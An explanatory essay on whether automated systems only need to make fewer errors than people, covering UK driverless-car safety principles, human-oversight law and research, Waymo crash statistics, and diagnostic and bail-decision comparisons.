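Even people who judge their own driving accurately can have good reason to want a car that is more than slightly safer than the average driver. The average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose that everyone drives the same distance and the worst tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes. Everyone else then has 44% fewer crashes than average, so a car that is only 10% safer than average would crash more often than they do. Total crashes would rise by 31% if these careful drivers all switched to it while the worst tenth kept driving, but would fall by 41% if only the worst tenth switched. Even a regulator who cares only about total crashes therefore has to consider who will use the car.

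British law compares driverless cars with careful drivers rather than average ones. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write safety principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer overall. A draft published by the Department for Transport in June 2026 says that any human driving data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the rules. It also says that the cars should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which a low average risk could hide.

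The Act would allow a higher standard, but the Department chose to require only that machines match careful and competent drivers. Some people who submitted evidence thought this unambitious for machines that never get tired. The Department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or how to measure it, and that requiring one would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation and delay the safety benefits. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports the choice on behalf of the technology industry and calls the standard "genuinely demanding". Participants in public workshops that the Department commissioned also viewed the standard more favourably once they understood that it was higher than that of the average driver.

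The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, and Parliament still has to approve the final principles.

The draft contains no percentage because the Department, which considered one, decided that British fleets would be too small for some time to show whether a car had met it. Officials will instead judge how a car behaves, for example whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. A car could do this well and still have a rare fault that no test triggered. The government would then have to find the fault on the road, through the yearly review of the fleet's performance that the Act requires.

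## The view that a person must check the machine

People who want a human in the loop want that person to catch each mistake before anyone acts on it, rather than in a yearly review.

### The case for a check

The simplest argument is a line of arithmetic. If a machine is wrong in 5% of cases and a person catches four errors in every five, only 1% of cases still go wrong:

5% × (1 − 0.8) = 1%

Without a checker, the machine would have to become five times as accurate to do as well. A hospital can hire a checker this year, but it may wait a long time for a machine that accurate.

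The sum holds only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the machine's. If both struggle with the same cases, she may catch only half of its errors, which would leave 2.5% of cases wrong. If she sees the machine's answer first and it sways her, she will catch even fewer. The sum also leaves out any correct decisions she changes to wrong ones.

The argument is therefore strongest when a person gives the case a second examination without knowing the machine's answer. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested a version of this on photographs of the back of the eye, with an AI replacing one of two human readers, as in Kelly and colleagues' simulation. In selected settings, the mixed pair performed about as well as two people, with much less human reading. Where one person now does the job, there is no second reader to replace, so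 an independent check takes about as much of that person's time as the job did before.

Another argument for human checks is that people can see what the data lack. Green (2022) opposes relying on these checks in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, but fairly explains why governments want them. Judges and social workers have to treat people alike and also respond to each person's circumstances, while an algorithm applies fixed rules and can't adapt to a new or unusual case. For example, a benefits officer may learn on the phone that a claimant missed an appointment because he was in hospital, which the form had no box for. This argument holds even if the machine uses its data perfectly. It is weaker when the person sees only what the machine sees, as when a radiologist has one scan and no patient history.

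People also want someone to answer to those affected. A woman who loses her benefit may want an official to hear her side, explain the decision and change it if it is wrong. A low error rate gives her none of this, but an appeals officer could, even if nobody had checked the original decision. Green points out that appeals put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, that many of them don't know they can appeal or can't afford to, and that the remedy may come too late. A check on every case at least covers people who would never complain.

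### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". The right has several exceptions and covers only decisions that have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. It applies regardless of the machine's error rate, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than any official.

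If "solely" is read literally, a bank could escape Article 22 by paying an employee to click "confirm" on every refusal. Regulators have tried to close this gap. According to Green, the EU's data-protection working party wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and Britain's Information Commissioner said that rubber-stamping doesn't count. Both also warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. The rate of agreement is a poor test when the program is good, because if it is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 99 cases out of 100 and a lazy one in all 100.

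The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight* says the overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output when they see fit, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names.

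The company that provides the system has the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a company can put a warning in the manual, but it doesn't decide how many scans a hospital gives each radiologist in a shift.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that nobody may act on an identification until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Both people start from the machine's match, so it could still mislead them both. The rule has exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

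Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The National Law Review reports that the duties will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

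Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that both laws oversimplify what a human in the loop does. They use the example of a driver with route-planning software. The software might offer one route, which the driver can only accept or reject. It might offer several and let the driver choose. Or the driver might use the software to plan the journey interactively, deciding when to leave and how often to stop while it works out the consequences.

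Chiodo and colleagues think that the last arrangement has the most potential to be safe, because the driver uses judgement at many points and the software's reasoning is easier to follow. But when the driver and the software both shape the route, it is harder to say which is responsible for a bad one. A lawmaker who cares most about being able to hold somebody responsible might therefore choose an arrangement that catches fewer errors.

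### Whom people blame

Two sets of experiments published in 2026 looked at how people assign blame when a doctor and an AI have both examined a patient who comes to harm. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues asked 282 people to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit. In the case, a 50-year-old has a brain scan in an emergency department. An AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives t-PA, a drug that is dangerous for someone with a bleeding brain, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

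Of the 142 jurors who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (75%) found that the radiologist had not met the duty of care. Of the 140 who read that the radiologist had looked once without the AI and then again with it, 74 (53%) found the same.

In both versions, the radiologist overruled a correct warning and the patient suffered the same injury, so the jurors were giving credit for a procedure that hadn't helped. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. That explanation is odd, because the radiologist disagreed with the machine. Perhaps a mistake seems more reasonable when a professional has looked twice and reached the same conclusion.

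More than half of the jurors found fault even after two readings. A radiologist who expects this may decide it is safer to go along with the AI's warnings, including the false ones, which would defeat the purpose of having a person check them. The experiment provides less evidence about cases where the AI misses something. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist in those cases.

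*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), by Choi, Kim and colleagues, examined how people judge the hospital rather than the doctor. In the first of two studies, 299 people, nearly all British, judged a case in which medical care had harmed a patient. On average, they rated the hospital's responsibility at 5.8 when an AI had acted alone, 5.1 when a doctor and an AI had worked together, and 4.7 when a doctor had acted alone.

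The second study, with 602 people, compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes how they differ. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers are worse for the hospital.

| Who handled the case | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaining | Likelihood of legal action |
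|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a doctor reviews its output | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Doctor makes an independent assessment that draws on the AI | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

When a doctor reviewed the AI's output, which is what many people mean when they ask for a human in the loop, the ratings did not differ significantly from those for AI alone. Only an independent assessment by the doctor clearly reduced blame on the hospital and the rated likelihood of complaints. The rated likelihood of legal action was also lower in that case, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.068).

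In both experiments, people were more forgiving when the doctor had formed her own judgement. The arithmetic also requires this, so a hospital that wants to avoid blame may end up with a better check. But neither experiment measured errors, so a hospital could learn from them how to look careful without learning whether its doctors catch errors.

### The nearest person takes the blame

A human in the loop may protect the organization more than the people affected by its decisions. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car built to crumple in a crash and protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation.

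One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

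Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage gave much less attention to the control room's designers, or to the managers who had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

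The accident at Three Mile Island also counts against the idea that letting people override an automatic system makes it safer. The automatic pumps were working correctly until operators acting on bad information switched them off.

Elish also discusses the Uber crash in Arizona that Woods cites as an example of harshness towards machines. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and when Elish wrote, the driver faced possible manslaughter charges. Woods and Elish could both be right, since people can be too hard on both the machine and the driver.

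Hospitals got less blame when a doctor took an active part, which fits Elish's account. But participants rated only the hospital, so the study can't show whether they blamed the doctor more. Radiologists seem to expect that doctors would get more blame. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for harm caused by an AI system, and another 41% wanted to share responsibility with the manufacturer.

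Supporters of human checks can accept most of Elish's argument, which is about people who have responsibility without control. An employer could give its checkers better information and enough time, or take on the liability itself. Either would cost money, which may be why employers prefer to leave the liability with the checker.

### Green's objection

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He argues that all three approaches fail, for two reasons.

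The first problem is that people can't do what the policies require. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. In research that Green cites, people followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning didn't reliably help, and sometimes led people to trust it more when it was wrong.

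A person who often overrules a machine may not improve on its decisions. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial. Some of them may have known things that the algorithm didn't, so the extra detentions don't by themselves prove that the judges were wrong. Green also reports that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which is harder to defend.

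Green's second reason is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad tool look acceptable. An agency can praise its algorithm as more objective than people, then answer critics by saying that people make the final decision. Austria's public employment service did roughly this with a program used in deciding what help to offer job seekers, praising its precision but describing it as a mere "second opinion".

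Green finds a similar contradiction in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing if they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the program. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and that if a score can change one, a judge's discretion doesn't remove the worry about its accuracy. The court could answer that a score may properly change the outcome of a close case as long as it isn't the only reason for the decision. But some people would then spend longer in prison because of the score, and the court would still have to ask whether the score is good enough to justify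 that.

Much of the evidence for Green's first reason comes from people who see the machine's advice before deciding, so it doesn't show that a reader who judges the case first would fail in the same way. Green says that asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the advice can improve the result. He also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, even though they are bad at knowing when to depart from it. His objection is much stronger against a reviewer who approves a machine's decisions than against an independent second reader. But an agency that bought the machine to save staff time is more likely to want the reviewer.

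### Making the agency prove its case

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which requires the agency to justify the whole arrangement before anyone uses it. He doesn't want the algorithm to decide alone. He would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the tool. For other uses, the agency would assess how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how far rigorous, public tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

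| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

The bottom left cell shows that Green doesn't oppose all automation. New Zealand's plan to let software accept simple injury claims might well belong in that cell.

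If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, Green would assume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. The agency would first run experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the tool. After adoption, it would have to keep monitoring how they respond to the algorithm, for example by checking whether their overrides differ by race.

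The agency would then publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology, and the council decides after a published report and a public meeting. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they responded, as they already do for new regulations.

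Someone who thinks that fewer errors is enough will object that the officials now making these decisions never had to pass such a test, and that their mistakes continue while the agency runs its experiments. Green could reply that the experiments compare the new arrangement with people deciding alone, so a real improvement should pass, though its deployment would be delayed. His proposal is more vulnerable to a problem Zerilli and colleagues describe, in which professionals stop paying attention after months of good results. An experiment that lasts an afternoon won't reveal this, so detecting it depends on monitoring after deployment, when the agency already has a reason to defend its choice.

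### Detroit and Allegheny County

In a case that became public in 2020, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The process had a human in the loop, since a detective and a commanding officer were responsible for the investigation and no rule obliged the police to act on the match. But according to Green, the match was clearly wrong and was the only basis for the arrest.

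A supporter of human checks can say that this was a check in name only. Someone who compared the man with the suspect's picture, without knowing about the match, might have seen the mistake at once. Green can reply that such checks usually turn out this way, and that the presence of a human then protected the system from blame. The companies behind it blamed the people who had used it. Detroit's police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", said that facial recognition hadn't failed, and noted that the two officers had been disciplined. This closely matches what Elish describes.

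The same chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If so, 96 of every 100 matches are false. An investigator who catches four in five of these still lets through about 19 false matches, along with at most 4 correct ones, so more than 80% of the matches that pass the check are wrong. The same check that cuts a 5% error rate to 1% is far from enough to make this system a safe basis for arrests. To reduce the share of wrong matches to 5%, the investigator would have to catch about 99.8% of the false ones.

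Green's process would have required the police to defend that 96% in public before using the system. They might have argued that a weak lead is still worth having if detectives then look for other evidence. They would then have had to show that detectives do look for it.

A human check seems to have worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate with the help of a score that estimates a child's chance of being removed from home within two years. Supervisors have full discretion over these decisions. An evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which Green cites as an exception to his general finding, found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. One likely reason is that they had information of their own from the caller's report. They did this even though the county required a written justification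 and a supervisor's approval for each override, which made it easier to agree with the algorithm.

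## Can machine and human error rates be compared?

Suppose 10,000 people come to a clinic for a test and 100 of them are ill. The clinic's doctors have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, while a program has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Per 10,000 people | Doctors | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people missed | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 990 | 495 |
| Total errors | 1,010 | 535 |

The program makes about half as many errors. But it misses 20 more ill people while raising 495 fewer false alarms, so it does more harm if a miss is worse than about 25 false alarms (495 ÷ 20). Many patients would say a miss is worse than that for a cancer that kills people when doctors find it late. In the NHS screening study, by contrast, simply counting errors misleadingly made the program look worse.

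The break-even point also depends on how common the illness is:

break-even = (share healthy ÷ share ill) × (gap in specificity ÷ gap in sensitivity)

If 1% of people are ill, the program avoids 99 × (5 ÷ 20), or about 25, false alarms for each extra case it misses. If 10% are ill, it avoids only 2.25, and if more than 20% are ill, it makes more errors in total than humans do. A program can therefore make fewer errors than humans in a clinic where few people are ill but more in a test where half the scans show disease, even if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings.

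Driving is easier to measure. Everyone agrees that a crash is bad, police keep records of crashes, and governments estimate how far people drive. But researchers still must make many choices before they can compare driverless cars with human drivers.

### Which crashes count

The 68% reduction in crashes that road-safety officials cited in July 2026 comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas between 2021 and 2024.

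Crashes involving human drivers and self-driving cars are reported very differently. American drivers don't report roughly half of their crashes to the police, or a third of those that injure someone. Until June 2025, companies operating self-driving cars had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator. One company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

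Teoh and colleagues narrowed the companies' reports down in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, that happened while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes. They also dropped two with no usable description, which left 736.
3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three talked it over. A crash in which an airbag went off always counted. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, it usually didn't.
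4. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which left 159 crashes.

Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver on board. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. People driving in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet go. Allowing for chance, the driverless rate was between 60% and 75% lower.

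The third step matters enormously, as the researchers' own counts show.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash left after step 2 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% more |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The top row is an unfair comparison because it counts all Waymo damage, even a scratched bumper, but only human crashes reported to the police. Still, it shows how easily someone could conclude from the same records that the cars are dangerous.

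Waymo would be no safer than people only if the researchers had wrongly set aside about 139 (45%) of the 308 Waymo crashes they judged too minor. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes set aside. If the researchers had put 16% of the 308 back, Waymo's crash rate would still have been 44% lower than the human rate.

Human rates vary just as much with the method of counting. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) discusses an estimate of one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles, based on leased ride-hail cars in San Francisco. The police-reported rate in Teoh and colleagues' data for the San Francisco area is 2.4 per million miles. Some assumptions behind the higher figure exaggerate it, according to the paper, but no plausible correction would bring it down to 2.4.

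Trends over time have the same problem. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may be real, but the regulator also raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so the two figures don't cover the same set of crashes.

### From Phoenix to Austin

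The overall reduction hides large differences between cities.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but one fewer crash would have put it 48% below, so the Austin result can be ignored for now.

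The San Francisco result deserves more attention, because 25 crashes are enough to take seriously. One possible explanation is that the human figure is too low. In the notes to an earlier data release, Waymo (2025) says that Californian police records systematically leave out crashes that only damage property. The injury figures fit this explanation. On injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, 77% lower in Los Angeles and 81% lower in Phoenix. But Los Angeles is also in California, and its gap for all crashes is large, so incomplete police records can't fully explain the San Francisco result.

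Across all four areas, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. This figure is based on 14 crashes, and the reports didn't give the severity of seven others. If all seven had injured someone, the reduction would have been 72%.

Part of the reduction exists because driverless cars often have nobody in them to injure. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Empty cars do avoid injuries to occupants, but a private car doesn't need to make an extra, empty trip to carry its driver. If half of Waymo's miles in the study were empty, it had about 0.56 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is still 62% below the human rate of 1.49 per million miles.

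These findings don't establish how safe other driverless cars are. The 159 crashes included 50 involving Cruise cars, and Cruise has since closed its driverless service, but only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) calls mileage the "critical denominator" that researchers lack for the rest of the industry.

This gap explains some of the public argument. Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) discussed robotaxis as a class. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that policymakers have to decide whether to let Waymo into their cities, and that lumping companies together obscures that decision. But a city council considering one of Waymo's rivals can't rely on Waymo's safety record.

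### Waymo's own figures

In September 2026 Waymo released figures for 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities, up to the end of June. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about three instead of 58.

Unlike IIHS, Waymo keeps its own minor injury crashes in the count and adds an estimate of human drivers' crashes that were not reported to police. It assumes that 32% go unreported, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises the human rate by 47%. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

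The correction is a national average, and Waymo concedes that it may not fit every city. But the company doesn't apply it to crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, and it reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. Empty cars can't explain that reduction, because Waymo's airbags inflate even when no one is inside.

Waymo also adjusts for location. Crowded streets have more crashes, so it gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This can make a large difference. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes around San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, leaving a factor of 3.6. Most of that probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and the surrounding suburbs.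 Although their estimates of the human crash rate differ by a factor of five, both analyses find that Waymo's cars are much safer.

A simpler mistake, confusing crashes with crashed vehicles, could reverse the result. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 would make an ordinary fleet look about 70% worse than it was.

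Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo has made impressive progress, but calls its claim to be saving lives already "hype". He thinks Waymo hadn't yet driven far enough to support any conclusion about deaths. He also objects to assuming that a software update never creates a new defect. Waymo's figures pool every version of its software, so they reflect the average of past versions better than the one on the road today. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would make each comparison too weak, and that recent miles make up most of the total.

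Koopman's broader complaint, according to Infobae, is that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down strange incidents and embarrassing traffic jams. Crash rates don't include cases where a car blocks a fire engine without hitting anything.

### How many miles without a death?

The "rule of three" gives the distance that a fleet has to cover without a death before anyone can conclude that it is less deadly than people. If cars kill someone at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance that they kill nobody in *n* miles is

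e^(−*rn*)

Statisticians usually want this chance to be below 5% before they rule out a rate of *r*. It reaches 5% when *rn* is about 3, so *n* has to be about 3 ÷ *r*. Americans suffer roughly 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so *n* is about 275 million miles. Koopman rounds the human rate to one death per 100 million miles and gets 300 million.

Automated cars would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death to show that they have a lower death rate than human drivers. Cars that were 20% safer than people would have only about a 9% chance of doing so, and would therefore usually fail the test. By contrast, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites an estimate that 725,000 miles without a crash would show, with 99% confidence, that a car crashes less often than people do.

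Koopman expected Waymo to need about 20 years to reach 300 million miles, but he was writing when it gave 50,000 rides a week. By June 2026 it was nearly there. However, its cars have been in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times lists three, none of them apparently Waymo's fault:

- In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of cars at a red light, and an empty Waymo was one of them.
- In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road.
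- In Dallas in August 2026, a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian.

The human crash figures include drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light, so a fair comparison has to count such crashes for both human drivers and automated systems, or for neither.

The first two crashes happened during the period covered by Waymo's latest figures. With two fatal crashes instead of none, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3, and the distance rises to nearly 580 million miles.

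The national death rate is the wrong comparison for this count, though, because it includes freeways and counts deaths, while the Waymo tally counts cars in fatal crashes, nearly all on city streets. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet covering 271 million miles would be in about six. Waymo's cars were in two, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. This rough estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% standard, so it suggests that the cars are less deadly than human drivers but doesn't quite prove it. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test fatal crashes separately.

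### Patients who exist only on paper

Doctors have no equivalent of crashes per mile, so researchers often give a program and some doctors the same cases and mark their answers. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by the physician Rajiva Gupta, describes a 2026 study in *Nature* of a system called MIRA. On 311 cases in simulated health records, MIRA got 87.8% of the diagnoses right and the physicians got 78.1%. MIRA was therefore wrong about 38 times, and the physicians, at their average rate, would have been wrong about 68 times.

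That is 44% fewer errors, which easily meets the standard of anyone who asks only that a machine make fewer errors than people. But a record contains only what somebody has entered. A doctor who meets a patient may notice that she is breathless after crossing the room, or may ask a question that nobody thought to write down. A simulated case also needs an agreed answer so that it can be marked, whereas some real patients leave hospital without a firm diagnosis. Real records can contain old mistakes copied from one doctor to another, and a simulation may have fewer of these.

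Some of these differences could favour the machine in practice. Physicians might do better in a quiet test than at work, where they may be at the end of a night shift with six other patients waiting. It isn't obvious whether the tests favour physicians or the machine overall.

All 311 answers also count equally toward the score, which is the same problem as in the clinic example. A correct diagnosis is only the start of treatment. Gupta points out that illnesses coexist, drugs interact and patients want different things. He also mentions a Kenyan trial in which AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure.

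### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes a decision makes it impossible to find out whether it was right. In American courts, a judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether a released defendant comes back, but not whether a jailed defendant would have.

Suppose that a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and jails 300. A program agrees with most of these decisions but would swap 100 people from each group. Of the 100 released defendants whom it would have jailed, 40 failed to return to court, so it would have prevented those 40 failures. We can't observe how many of the 100 people it would have released would have failed to return, because they were in jail. If the number is 15, the program would have led to 25 fewer failures than the judge. If the judge had noticed signs of risk in the courtroom and the number is 60, the program would have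 led to 20 more.

Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records also means assuming that the judge knew nothing beyond the record. Whether the judge did know more is a large part of what the comparison is supposed to test.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a way round part of the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using court data from New York City. Some judges there release more people than others, and chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 900 people in every 1,000 and a strict judge releases 800. The comparison then works like this:

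1. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, whose behaviour is on record.
2. Have the program pick the 100 riskiest and treat them as jailed.
3. Compare the remaining 800 with the 800 whom the strict judge released.

Every defendant in both final groups was released, so the researcher doesn't have to guess what any of them would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. They counted failure to appear in court as crime.

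The three steps test only how well a program chooses extra people to jail. They can't show what would happen if it released someone whom even the most lenient judge had jailed. Judges may also care about things the program doesn't predict, such as whether a defendant has children at home.

Lenders face the same difficulty, since a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Hospitals do too, because a patient whom everyone clears doesn't usually get a biopsy. Kelly and colleagues reduced this problem in breast screening by waiting 39 months for missed cancers to appear, but nobody can do the same for a defendant whose trial is over.

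### Which human?

Waymo and IIHS compare driverless cars with everyone who drives in the same places. This is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if the cars replaced a typical mix of drivers. But as Teoh and colleagues point out, it measures how people actually drive, not how well they could drive.

Koopman has proposed a stricter standard for legal liability, based on an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver", which resembles Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo uses a similar imaginary driver in some of its collision-avoidance tests. The company doesn't publish a crash rate for sober drivers because, although police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

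Rough arithmetic can still show whether the choice would matter. In the earlier example with a dangerous tenth of drivers, the careful majority had 44% fewer crashes than average. If injury crashes followed that pattern, a car with 82% fewer than average would still have about 68% fewer than the careful majority.

Some critics say the average also includes old cars, so the comparison may largely show that automatic braking works. Waymo describes a study with the insurer Swiss Re that tested this using insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Older cars therefore seem to explain very little of the difference, although the study was still under peer review when Waymo described it.

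Professional drivers may be a tougher comparison. A New York report found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, calls this wrong and says that the San Francisco crash at the red light makes up a third of the statistical case. If the case rests on three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, allowing for chance alone. Comparing Waymo with ride-hail drivers is still sensible, since many people who take a Waymo would otherwise have taken an Uber. But Waymo says that no public data on ride-hail drivers' crashes and mileage are good enough to do this across a wide range of crashes.

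A patient should compare a diagnostic machine with the doctor she would otherwise have seen, because comparing it with the average doctor can overstate its benefit to her. On the *Nature* figures, a hospital whose specialists were right 90% of the time would get worse diagnoses by using MIRA instead, while one whose doctors were right 70% of the time would get much better ones.

Without an automated system, some patients would see no one. Gupta thinks AI could extend primary care in parts of India where specialists are scarce. Compared with no doctor at all, even the mediocre program in the clinic example looks good, because it finds 60 of the 100 ill people who would otherwise go undiagnosed. But it also flags 495 healthy people, so somebody has to examine 555 people in total. If the district can examine only 100 of them and picks at random, it will find about 11 who are ill.

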